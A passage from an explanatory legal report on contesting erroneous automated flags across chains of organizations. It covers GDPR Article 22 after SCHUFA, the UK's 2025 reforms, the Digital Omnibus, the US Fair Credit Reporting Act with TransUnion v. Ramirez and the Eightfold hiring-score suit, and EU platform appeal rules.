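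SCHUFA then needed one of the three exceptions to the prohibition. The Wiesbaden court found only one German provision that might authorize the scoring, and doubted that it was enough, because it regulated how businesses use scores, not how agencies create them. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges. If the provision was not enough, SCHUFA would have been breaking the prohibition.

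The contract exception is also hard for a source to use. Ruth has a contract with her bank but not with the screening firm. The text refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could arguably include the bank, but the firm would still have to show that its automated flag was necessary for that contract.

The ruling was an important win for people in decision chains, but it came more than five years after OQ's complaint, and her case then had to return to Wiesbaden. SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score.

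### Does Ruth's bank draw strongly on the flag?

Whether the ruling helps Ruth depends on how her bank uses flags. The table shows three possible practices, with invented closure rates.

| What the bank does | Accounts closed per 100 flags | Is the firm's flag a decision? | Is the bank's closure solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its software closes every flagged account | 100 | Almost certainly | Yes |
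| An employee looks at each flag and usually follows it | 90 | Probably | Probably not, unless the employee's role is symbolic |
| An employee weighs the flag with other evidence | 30 | Probably not | No |

In the first case, Ruth can contest the flag at the firm and the closure at the bank. She probably needs to do both, because the firm can't reopen her account.

The ruling makes the most difference in the second case. Before it, the bank could say that a person had made the decision, and the firm could say that it had made none, so Article 22 might have covered neither. Now the bank employee's involvement doesn't exempt the firm from Article 22. Ruth could ask someone at the firm to compare her passport with the fraud record, which would probably settle the matter.

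In the third case she may have no right under Article 22 to contest anything, even though the flag was just as wrong. She would have to rely on the GDPR's rules on access and correction, which apply whether or not there was an automated decision.

The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the share of flags that a bank follows can mislead. Suppose the third bank closes 30 of every 100 flagged accounts but only one in 1,000 of the others. Flagged customers are then 300 times as likely to lose their accounts, though most keep them. The second bank might follow 90 flags in 100, but if its employees would have closed 80 of those accounts anyway because of their payment history, the flags changed the outcome for only ten people. A court would find stronger reliance at the second bank if it asked how often the bank follows flags, but might find it at the third if it asked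 how much difference a flag makes.

The ruling also applies more clearly to some sources than to others. It concerned a credit score produced by an agency's software. A firm that automatically matches names and labels the result as likely fraud is similar, because it also sends an automated judgment about a person. The ruling applies less clearly to Cifas markers and Facewatch reports, because employees decide to file them. A bank or shop may rely on these just as heavily, but the source can argue that its own part wasn't solely automated.

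### Can a source be responsible for conduct it can't see?

An obvious objection to the test is that it judges the firm by what its customers do. The firm could send the same flag about Ruth to all three banks and make a "decision" only in the first two cases. It might not know which cases those were. A bank could also change its procedure without telling the firm, and the firm's previously lawful activity could then need one of the three exceptions.

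The objection is weaker because the firm has ways to find out how customers use its flags. It chooses its customers and writes its contracts, so it could require them to report how often they follow its flags and whether employees see other evidence first. Under the GDPR, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies. A company that sells flags as a reason to close accounts should also expect banks to close accounts. If it still can't tell how customers use a flag, it could offer a human review to everyone it flags and pay only for the reviews people request.

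The firm could also use contracts to weaken the test, by making every bank promise not to rely mainly on its flags and then pointing to the promise when someone complained. The Amsterdam judgments suggest that courts should look at what employees actually do, but a court would need the bank's records to find that out. OQ benefited from a national court's finding that lenders nearly always followed low scores, whereas Ruth knows only what happened to her own accounts. Three closures in a week suggest strong reliance, but they don't show what each bank did with other customers' flags.

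Without the ruling, both organizations could avoid the duties in Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The test is hard to apply, but exempting the organization that has the evidence seems worse.

### How much must the source explain?

In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice decided who might have to explain a score, but not how much they had to explain. It took up that question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her too great a credit risk. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

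The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. She had to be able to understand the explanation and use it to contest the decision, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the outcome. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of some decisions.

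That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, which Huang and Grote consider an inefficient way to find errors in data. If the firm told Ruth that a different surname would have cleared her, she would learn that her name had caused the match, but not that the fraud record belonged to another woman. She can also ask for the personal data the firm holds about her, which will probably be more useful. If she finds a stranger's address or date of birth in it, she can prove the mistake.

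Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy to withhold information. The Court ruled that a company can't refuse access on that ground alone, and that national law can't rule out access in every case involving a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Amsterdam court had also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for Uber and Ola to withhold explanations from drivers.

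The same procedure applies when the information includes another person's data. The screening firm might reasonably say that it can't show Ruth another woman's fraud record. An authority could compare the two women's details and tell Ruth only whether they match. But Ruth would have to complain first, and OQ waited about 20 months for the Hessian authority's answer.

### Correcting the flag and its copies

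The GDPR's rights of access and correction apply whether or not anyone has made an automated decision. They may matter more for Ruth than Article 22, particularly if her bank treats the flag as only one factor in its decision.

Under Article 15, Ruth can ask the bank for any available information about where it got data that she didn't provide, and she can ask the firm who received its flag. The Court of Justice ruled in January 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people can normally demand the names of the actual recipients, not just a general category such as "banks". These two requests would let her trace the chain in both directions.

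The GDPR's rules might not work quickly enough. A controller normally has one month to answer a request and can take two more if it is complex. If Ruth waits a month to learn the firm's name from her bank and another month for the firm's answer, her 60 days' notice will be over before she has asked for a correction. In principle she shouldn't have to ask, because the firm should have told her about its processing by the time it first sent out the flag. But this duty has exceptions, including when telling people would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, and national laws can restrict access to prevent crime. A firm that looks for fraudsters will probably rely on both.

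Article 16 gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected. This right suits a case of mistaken identity, because whether the fraud record is about her is a question of fact. It is harder to call a score inaccurate. If the firm rated her 87 out of 100 using correct data, it could say that 87 accurately records what its model predicted, and her real complaint would be about the model.

While the firm checks a disputed record, Ruth can ask it under Article 18 to restrict the record's use. The firm could then store the record but generally not pass it on, which would keep a fourth bank from acting on it. This is the closest the GDPR comes to interim relief, but it covers only the data, so banks that have already acted on the flag don't have to reopen her accounts.

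Article 19 requires a controller that corrects, erases or restricts data to tell each organization that received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Ruth asks, the controller must also tell her who those organizations are. A firm that bills its customers for flags would find it hard to argue that it can't identify who received them. In the earlier example, where each bank had an 80% chance of receiving a correction, proper compliance with Article 19 would raise that chance to nearly 100%.

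A bank that hears of the correction must correct its own copy, because the GDPR requires every controller to keep its data accurate. If it passed the flag to anyone else, it must tell them as well. But Article 19 would not require the bank to reopen Ruth's account.

Copied records can cause trouble even if they were accurate when copied. On the same day as its ruling on scores, the Court of Justice decided two joined cases (C-26/22 and C-64/22), in which two people challenged the Hessian authority's decisions on their complaints about SCHUFA. German courts had released both of them from their remaining debts after insolvency. The official online register deleted such entries after six months to give people a fresh start, but SCHUFA copied them and kept them for three years. The Court held that a credit agency can't keep this information longer than the public register does. Without that rule,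 the database that lenders actually consulted would still have listed the two people as a risk after the official register had deleted their entries.

The ruling applies directly to the source, and nobody has to show how a bank used the entry. But it is narrow. Ruth's fraud record may come from a private database with no legal expiry date, so the firm may have no public deadline to follow.

In the same cases, the CJEU held that a data protection authority's decision on a complaint is subject to full judicial review. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that judges should check only whether the authority had handled the complaint properly. If the authority handling Ruth's complaint wrongly accepted the firm's account, a court could examine whether the firm had broken the law. Cifas, by contrast, checks whether its member followed the right procedures.

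### Who pays for the damage?

Ruth would have an easier time if she could treat the firm and the banks as one. Article 26 allows something like this for joint controllers, organizations that together decide why and how to use personal data. They must agree who handles which duties and make the essence of the agreement available to people, but a person can exercise their rights against any of them. If the firm and the banks were joint controllers, Ruth could take her correction request to her own bank, which would have to arrange an answer.

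Buying a flag probably isn't enough to make the bank a joint controller. In its question to the Court of Justice, the Wiesbaden court described the lender as a separate "third-party controller". The argument for joint control is stronger for a shared list if the members contribute records and jointly set the rules for using them. But the Court of Justice has held in earlier cases that joint responsibility covers only the operations that organizations decide on together, so three banks might share responsibility for a fraud list but not for one bank's choice to close an account.

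Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for financial and non-financial harm. Ruth would have to show that someone broke the GDPR, that she suffered damage, and that the violation caused the damage. If several controllers were involved in the same processing and each bears some responsibility for the damage, she can recover full compensation from any one of them. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible.

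Suppose the closures cost Ruth €900 in late fees and a lost deposit on an apartment. If the rule applied, she could claim the whole €900 from the firm, which could then ask the banks for their share. That would spare her the usual dispute in which each organization blames the other. But the firm would argue that its matching and the bank's closure were separate kinds of processing, and that the bank's free choice caused the loss. SCHUFA doesn't settle the first argument, but it helps her answer the second, because if a court finds that the bank drew strongly on the flag, it will be harder to call the closure independent.

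A claim against the bank is weaker if it had no reason to doubt the flag and corrected its records as soon as it heard of the mistake. Many people's losses would also be smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. Mark, the father whom Google locked out, decided against suing for roughly that reason, although his case arose in the United States.

### The UK's new rules

UK law has diverged from the EU's since Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. For most significant automated decisions, organizations no longer need one of the three exceptions and can generally use any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data, except a new ground that covers certain recognized interests. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

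The Act keeps safeguards for people affected. They must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Its main change is therefore to make it easier for organizations to automate decisions lawfully.

The Act also defines "solely" in a way that could help against an enforcer. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. An employee who follows 90 flags in 100 after a quick look might not be meaningfully involved, in which case Ruth could contest the closure at the bank. A scheme like HMRC's child benefit checks, in which staff suspended payments based on another department's data, would raise a similar question. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so the answer could change.

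It is less clear whether British law reaches the source. The Court of Justice decided SCHUFA after the UK had left the EU's legal system, so British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it. The British safeguards also apply only when a controller has taken a significant decision, so a British screening firm could still make SCHUFA's original argument that only the bank decided. A court might reject that argument because of the gap in protection it would leave, but Ruth couldn't count on that.

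### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU is revising its own rules too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws and repeal others, including rules protecting businesses that sell through online platforms. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the proposal.

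Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions. The Commission wanted it to say instead that companies may make such decisions under certain conditions. These conditions were much the same as the exceptions, so the rewording might not have changed many cases. But a prohibition with exceptions is usually better for the person affected, because courts tend to read exceptions narrowly.

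The Commission also wanted to settle when automation is "necessary" for a contract. Under its proposal, a bank could rely on this exception even if an employee could have made the decision. Ruth could no longer argue, as she can now, that her bank doesn't need software to close accounts because it managed without it for decades.

Member states resisted at first. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, reported that the Council's first compromise appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. But part of the proposal returned in April 2026, when an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a version that kept the prohibition but added the clarification about contracts. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again began with the person's right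 not to be subject to such decisions and kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

That compromise would leave SCHUFA largely intact, because it doesn't change what counts as a decision. Ruth could still argue that the firm's flag was a decision, and if the firm relied on the contract exception, she would keep her right to contest it. She would mainly lose the chance to argue that the firm or bank should never have automated the decision.

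The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the Council's proposals on personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22. Automated decisions were probably not among the main disputes by then, but the omission doesn't show whether the compromise on contracts survived unchanged.

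A less noticed part of the package could affect Ruth sooner. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Ruth wants her file so she can get her bank account back, which a company might call another purpose. The Council's May draft was narrower and required the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. One of its examples of abuse was a request meant to harm a court case. Gathering evidence for a lawsuit is different, but a bank facing a claim might treat it as the same thing.

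Workers have the same concern. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described in *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. The Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights at work, so a strict reading of "other purposes" could have blocked a request like theirs before any court considered Article 22.

Parliament hasn't agreed on its position. In June, MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft. Members have since submitted more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*,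 Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament can't start negotiating a final text with the Council until it does, so for now Ruth's rights in the EU depend on the existing Article 22 and on how strongly her bank relied on the flag.

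## How well do dispute rights work in credit reporting and screening?

Under the GDPR, Ruth can contest the screening firm's flag as an automated decision only if her bank relied on it heavily. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 instead places duties on the companies that compile reports about people, the businesses that supply the data and the businesses that use the reports. It is probably the longest-running test of whether placing duties on every organization in the chain can get a wrong flag corrected.

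Congress was worried about files that people couldn't see. Senator William Proxmire described a company with dossiers on the drinking, marriages and morals of 45 million Americans, collected largely by talking to neighbors. A Senate report warned that people who don't know they were rejected because of a report on them have no chance to "tell [their] side of the story". Both statements appear in Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which opened a 2026 lawsuit over AI scores for job applicants.

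The FCRA applies to consumer reporting agencies, which regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. It covers a report if the information bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life, and businesses use it, or the agency expects them to use it, as a factor in decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or certain other matters. Unlike the EU's SCHUFA test, the FCRA requires only that the report be one factor in the decision. If the FCRA covered the screening firm's flags, Ruth could dispute hers even if her bank had weighed it against other evidence.

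A chain can still fall outside the Act because of the decision's purpose. For example, a shop that turns someone away because of a shared list of suspected thieves probably isn't making a decision about credit, insurance or a job.

### Who has to do what?

The Act calls the business that supplies data to the source a "furnisher." Ruth's bank probably can't see that far back in the chain.

| Role under the Act | In Ruth's case | Main duties when she disputes a record |
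|---|---|---|
| User | The bank | Tell her that it acted on a report, and name the agency |
| Consumer reporting agency | The screening firm | Show her the file, investigate for free, and correct or delete what is wrong or unverifiable |
| Furnisher | The company that supplied the fraud record | Investigate when the agency passes on the dispute, and report back |

Before employers reject someone because of a report, they must also give that person a copy of it and a description of their rights. A bank can wait to notify an applicant until after it has decided.

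### Following one dispute

Suppose Ruth lives in Ohio and the FCRA covers the firm's flags. The bank's letter names the firm, so she asks for her file and finds a fraud record with another woman's date of birth. Five days after the letter, the firm receives her dispute and a copy of her passport.

Under U.S. law (*15 USC 1681i*), the firm normally has 30 days to investigate, plus up to 15 more if she sends further relevant information during that time. It should therefore finish by day 35, or day 50 at the latest, and then has up to five business days to send her the result. She should hear shortly before the bank closes her account on day 60, if not earlier. That is much faster than a dispute through Cifas, which could take about twelve weeks. But the bank doesn't have to wait for the result and could block the account in the meantime.

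Companies can answer a dispute on time without investigating it properly. Suppose the firm's software reduces Ruth's letter to a code meaning "not this person" and sends only the code to the furnisher. The furnisher's software compares the name on the flag with the name in its own records, finds that they match, and replies "verified". Both companies have met their deadlines without anyone looking at the passport. Ruth could argue in court that this wasn't the "reasonable reinvestigation" the Act requires, but she would first have to find a lawyer.

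If the code had made the furnisher's software compare dates of birth, the two companies could have found the mistake in seconds, so the code itself isn't necessarily the problem. Codes suit common errors that the form's designers anticipated, such as a debt that the lender forgot to mark as paid. They are much less useful when the best evidence is unusual, because the form may have no place for it.

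If the firm rejects the dispute, Ruth can add a statement to her file. The firm generally has to include it in later reports unless it considers the statement frivolous or irrelevant. A bank employee might read the statement, but software that closes every flagged account probably won't use it.

If Ruth wins, she can have the firm notify banks that received its report in the previous six months, or employers that received it in the previous two years, but she has to ask and name them. Under the GDPR, the firm would normally have to tell every recipient without being asked. Neither law requires the banks to reopen her accounts.

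The FCRA does more than most laws to stop an error from returning. An agency must have reasonable procedures to keep deleted information from reappearing. If it puts the information back, it must tell the person within five business days and identify the furnisher, according to the U.S. Code (2017). These rules would help Ruth if the firm's next data update restored the same record. They might not help if the other woman committed another fraud and the software matched it to Ruth too, because the firm could call that record new information.

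### A refused car and 8,185 alerts

The best-known case about the Act's limits began with a matching error much like Ruth's. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife and father-in-law. After they chose a car and negotiated the terms, the dealership ran a credit check. A salesman told Ramirez that Nissan wouldn't sell him the car because he was on "a terrorist list", according to an appeals court opinion that TransUnion (2020) reprinted when it took the case to the Supreme Court. His wife had to buy the car in her own name.

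The report came from TransUnion, one of the country's main credit reporting agencies. The company sold lenders an extra service that compared their customers with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American businesses generally can't deal with. The software compared only first and last names. Ramirez's name was similar but not identical to one on the list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021).

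Checking dates of birth would have removed most such errors. If adults' dates of birth were spread evenly over 60 years, two unrelated people with the same name would have about a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing one. Among 8,185 accidental matches, we would expect less than one shared date. Some entries on a list like this may lack a full date, so a few more false matches would probably remain.

Ramirez learned about the alert from the dealership and asked TransUnion, which had created it, for his file the next day. TransUnion's response was confusing. The copy of his file didn't include the alert. TransUnion told him in a separate letter that his name was a potential match, but it didn't enclose the summary of his rights that it had sent with the file.

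He sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people with similar alerts. Hinshaw's *TransUnion Hit with Record $60 Million Dollar Verdict in FCRA Class Action*, a law firm's account, reports that the jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages, which the Act provides without proof of financial loss, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, for a total of about $60 million. The appeals court cut the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, four times the statutory damages, which reduced the total to about $40 million.

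In June 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that award by five votes to four in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The question was standing, the rule that people can sue in federal court only if they have suffered a concrete injury. TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports with the alerts for 1,853 members of the class. The Court compared their injury to defamation and allowed their claim that TransUnion hadn't used reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. The other 6,332 members, or 77%, had the same kind of alert, but the two sides agreed that no creditor had received their reports during the seven months the lawsuit covered. The Court likened their alerts to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer and ruled that they lacked standing to bring the claim.

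TransUnion argued that even the 1,853 had no good claim, because it had called them only potential matches, which was literally true. The Court rejected the argument. The ruling matters for decision chains because sources often describe their flags as possibilities and leave the enforcer to draw a conclusion, as the Nissan salesman seems to have done on the spot.

Many of the other 6,332 people probably never knew about the alert and lost nothing because of it, which gives the majority's view some appeal. But their risk wasn't remote, because if the same share of the remaining files had gone to creditors in every seven-month period, more than half of the 6,332 would have had an alert sent out within two years. That estimate may be too high, since people who often apply for credit were more likely to be among the 1,853 already. The Court said that people at risk might be able to seek an order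 to prevent the harm, but not damages for a risk that never materialized.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the Court's three liberals, thought people could sue if their own legal rights had been violated. Justice Elena Kagan objected separately that the Court was blocking a lawsuit that Congress had specifically allowed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*.

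The ruling makes it harder to enforce the duties that would help people before an enforcer acts on an error, when the error is easiest to fix. Only Ramirez himself could sue over TransUnion's confusing letters, partly because there was no evidence that other members of the class had opened theirs. The ruling also made careless matching much cheaper for the source. At the appeals court's rate, damages for 1,853 people would be about $9 million instead of $40 million.

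### When the file is right and the score is wrong

Unlike Ramirez, who could point to a false alert, a person may have nothing to point to if the error is in the software that calculates a score. On August 17, 2026, a federal court in Georgia gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement over a coding error at a credit reporting agency, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The plaintiffs said the error changed some of the scores and other credit data that the agency sent to third parties between March 17 and April 8, 2022.

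Someone who lost a loan in those three weeks could have requested their file, checked every debt and payment, and found no mistake. The dispute procedure covers the information in a person's file, so it is poorly suited to finding a fault in the calculation. The settlement is based on a different duty, to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of reports. That duty doesn't require each person to identify the fault, but reaching even a preliminary settlement took more than four years. Compensation also comes too late for a lender to reconsider an application from 2022.

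Federal agencies can act without waiting for individual complaints, but they can run into procedural trouble too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which helps enforce the Act, sued a credit reporting agency in California over alleged violations. The court dismissed the claims because the Bureau had sued too late. The two sides had agreed in writing to pause the deadline, but the agreement left out the defendant's name, which the Bureau said was a mutual mistake. In October 2025 the judge let the amended claims proceed, according to Orrick's *District court allows CFPB’s amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025). That decision was about timing and didn't establish that the company had broken the law.

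In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the Bureau also withdrew its 2024 guidance on how the Act could apply to algorithmic scores for workers, according to FindLaw. The Act itself didn't change, so the courts must now decide whether it covers such scores.

### Are Eightfold's applicant scores consumer reports?

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, a company whose hiring software PayPal uses. They sued in California under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and a similar state law. Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, had applied for two senior jobs at PayPal on December 17, 2025. The web address of each application page included Eightfold's name. She didn't get an interview.

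Eightfold's software gives each applicant for a job a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. According to the complaint, a language model first compares the applicant's profile with the job description, looking for similar work even if the job titles differ. The software then considers details such as overlapping skills, seniority and resemblance to successful employees. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past applications combines these into a prediction of success. The applicants say employers typically look only at people with high scores.

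The applicants suing Eightfold argue that it is a consumer reporting agency and that they should have been able to see and dispute its reports. Unlike the claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, theirs don't depend on showing that the software discriminates. Eightfold replies that it is a software company whose customers use its product internally. In a brief described in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, and argued that the Act doesn't cover "every party or software that touches consumer information".

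The answer may depend on where the information comes from.

| What the software uses to score an applicant | Is the score a consumer report? |
|---|---|
| Only the application and the employer's own records | Eightfold's argument is strongest, because the employer is analyzing what it already has |
| The same, with a model trained on other employers' data | Unclear; the CFPB's withdrawn guidance said this could count |
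| Information about the applicant from outside sources as well | The applicants' argument is strongest, because this is closest to a traditional background report |

The complaint describes the last of these. It cites Eightfold's privacy policy as evidence that the company builds profiles with data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. It also alleges that Eightfold collected Kistler's location data and browsing activity, but only "upon information and belief", which means her lawyers haven't confirmed it. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Eightfold's denial doesn't settle the matter yet.

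TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that a ruling against Eightfold would stretch developers' responsibility too far, and that legislators should decide the question. Congress wasn't thinking of language models in 1970, but it was already worried about computers. One speaker in the debate feared that people's lives would be reduced to "impersonal 'blips'" in a machine. The Act also defines an agency by what it does, whatever technology it uses.

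Winning would give applicants more notice than most people in a decision chain get. Employers would have to tell them about the report, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them. If the software had overlooked ten years of Kistler's experience, she could point this out. She would find it harder to dispute a score of 2.5 that was based on correct information. An employer could also easily fill the job during a 30-day investigation.

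The potential cost helps explain why Eightfold is fighting the case. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026). If 10,000 applicants each proved one such violation, together they could receive $1 million to $10 million under that law alone.

The case has since moved to federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), so the *Ramirez* ruling applies. The applicants say employers received their scores, which makes their position more like that of the 1,853 than the 6,332. But many of their claims are about missing notices and permissions, and they may have to show that the omissions caused a concrete injury. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, and it filed its final arguments in July. On October 1, Mills still described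 the question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

### Which duties are worth copying?

The duty to name the agency is probably the most useful for decision chains. It costs very little, and anyone can tell from the letter whether the bank complied. In the earlier example, naming the source to every wrongly flagged person would have doubled the number cleared everywhere, with nothing else changed. The 30-day deadline is also easy to check and gets people an answer while it might still help.

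The duty to investigate is the one most likely to become a formality. A company can prove that it replied on time more easily than it can prove that it considered the evidence, and the cheapest way to investigate is to ask the furnisher whether its data is correct. Lawsuits can't show how often agencies stop there, because agencies may resolve many disputes properly without a lawsuit. A regulator could find out by sending agencies disputes about records it knows to be wrong and counting how many they correct.

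Reporting agencies have a reasonable defense for some of these failures. An agency usually can't know whether someone paid a debt or committed fraud, while the furnisher often can. If the furnisher confirms its record, the agency may have little basis for overruling it. Lenders also need to avoid doing business with people on the Treasury's list, so an agency might rather send them too many possible matches than too few.

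That defense is much weaker for mistaken identity. Even if the Treasury's list were entirely accurate, Ramirez would still have been flagged, because TransUnion's own software made the match. Likewise, in Ruth's case, the furnisher can truthfully confirm that a woman with her name committed fraud, so asking it to verify the record won't reveal the mistake. The screening firm has to check whether the record is about her.

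## What do platform, gig-work and AI laws add?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act puts duties on the source as well as the enforcer. Newer laws on online platforms, gig work and AI put most of their duties on the organization that deals directly with the person, which is usually the enforcer in a decision chain. They often give people a reason for the decision and a reviewer to appeal to, but that person may have no control over the flag. The table compares four EU laws.

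| Law | Must the notice name the source? | Who hears the appeal? | Can the appeal change an outside flag? | Does the result bind other organizations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Only where "strictly necessary" | The platform, then an outside dispute body | No | No, and the outside body's decision doesn't bind the platform either |
| Platform Work Directive | Not expressly | The platform | No | No |
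| Platform-to-business regulation | No, but the platform must give the contents of outside complaints | The platform, then a mediator | No | No |
| AI Act | No | Nobody, though people can ask for an explanation or complain to a regulator | No | No |

### Appeals against online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content and enforce their own rules. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or closes an account because of something the user posted must explain why. It must disclose whether someone reported the user and whether it used automated tools, but it may identify who made the report only if that is strictly necessary.

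Some reports come from trusted flaggers, expert organizations whose reports platforms must handle first under Article 22. Lawmakers deliberately created this decision chain between flagger and platform. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) certifies both trusted flaggers and the outside bodies that hear users' disputes. If a platform finds that a flagger has sent many inaccurate reports, it must tell the regulator, which can withdraw the flagger's status. That may improve future reports, but the DSA gives users no way to make a flagger withdraw a mistaken one. If the flagger sent the same report to five platforms, the user may have to appeal to each platform separately.

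Users appeal first to the platform itself under Article 20 of the DSA, which has helped far more people than any other part of the law. The appeal is free, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to software. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions this way, and platforms have reversed about 50 million (30%).

Those figures don't show how many of the decisions began with another organization's flag. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own rules, not to remove content reported as illegal. Trusted flaggers therefore probably prompted a small share of the decisions, although a platform can also cite its own rules when it removes content a flagger reported.

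The rules fit poorly when a platform acts on information about a person instead of something they posted. In the earlier example, one company wrongly shared a father's email address with others. If a second platform closed his account, it could argue that the DSA's appeal rights don't apply because the closure had nothing to do with his posts. Hungary's dispute body has rejected complaints from people who lost their accounts after being hacked, because it couldn't identify a separate decision they could challenge.

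### What does a win by default prove?

Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays most of the cost and must cooperate in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, brought together reports from five of the nine certified bodies. (Two of them work for User Rights, one of the five, and the rest for a company that sells moderation services.)

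User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, but many users won because the platform hadn't supplied the evidence. In cases about restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to send the content, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those favored the user. When it carried out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of cases.

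Another body, Appeals Centre Europe, issues a "default decision" in the user's favor when a platform doesn't supply the content. It has issued more than 7,000 of these. It was able to examine the content in about 3,000 other decisions, and sided with the user in 59% of them. Users won about 88% of all these decisions, but that rate reflects missing evidence more than bad moderation.

Even 59% isn't the error rate for moderation as a whole. As with other appeals, strong cases are probably overrepresented, although platforms may fix their most obvious mistakes before an outside body rules. Platforms also influence which cases the body can examine. For Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, the Commission's figure was 52% of closed cases, out of more than 1,800 disputes the outside bodies reviewed.

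Default decisions make sense because, without them, a platform could block any dispute by withholding the content. In roughly its first ten months, Appeals Centre Europe received no content from YouTube and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*.

But a default win helps much less in a decision chain, because it shows only that the platform didn't produce its evidence. A second company with the same flag would have no reason to delete it. The problem is worst for suspended accounts. In the vast majority of these disputes, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). Sometimes they may have no choice, since a platform can hardly send suspected child abuse images to a private dispute body. A father in Mark's position could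 win by default without anyone deciding that his photos were innocent.

Winning doesn't guarantee that the platform will act, either. User Rights counted how often complainants got what they wanted, including when the platform backed down early. The rate was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta's platforms. If someone had the same dispute with all three companies, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of succeeding at all three would be less than 3% (0.69 × 0.53 × 0.07). The real chance could be higher or lower, because each company's users bring different kinds of cases. But the large differences suggest that a user's chances depend heavily on whether the company cooperates.

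Few people reach an outside body. The five bodies reported tens of thousands of eligible disputes, while platforms left about 115 million decisions unchanged after internal appeals. But Appeals Centre Europe received 128 cases on May 28, 2026, up from 23 on its first day in November 2024, according to Tech Policy Press (2026).

### Two weeks to answer a gig worker

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who find work through apps, including many who are self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system supported the decision, the worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. They can then request a review, and the company must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if that isn't possible, pay compensation. It must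 also take steps to prevent similar decisions, including changing the system if necessary.

The courier Pa Edrissa Manjang waited more than two years for his settlement, so the directive's two-week deadline for a reply would be a big improvement, although it doesn't apply in the UK. The directive also requires a company that discovers a faulty check to deal with the fault as well as the worker's account.

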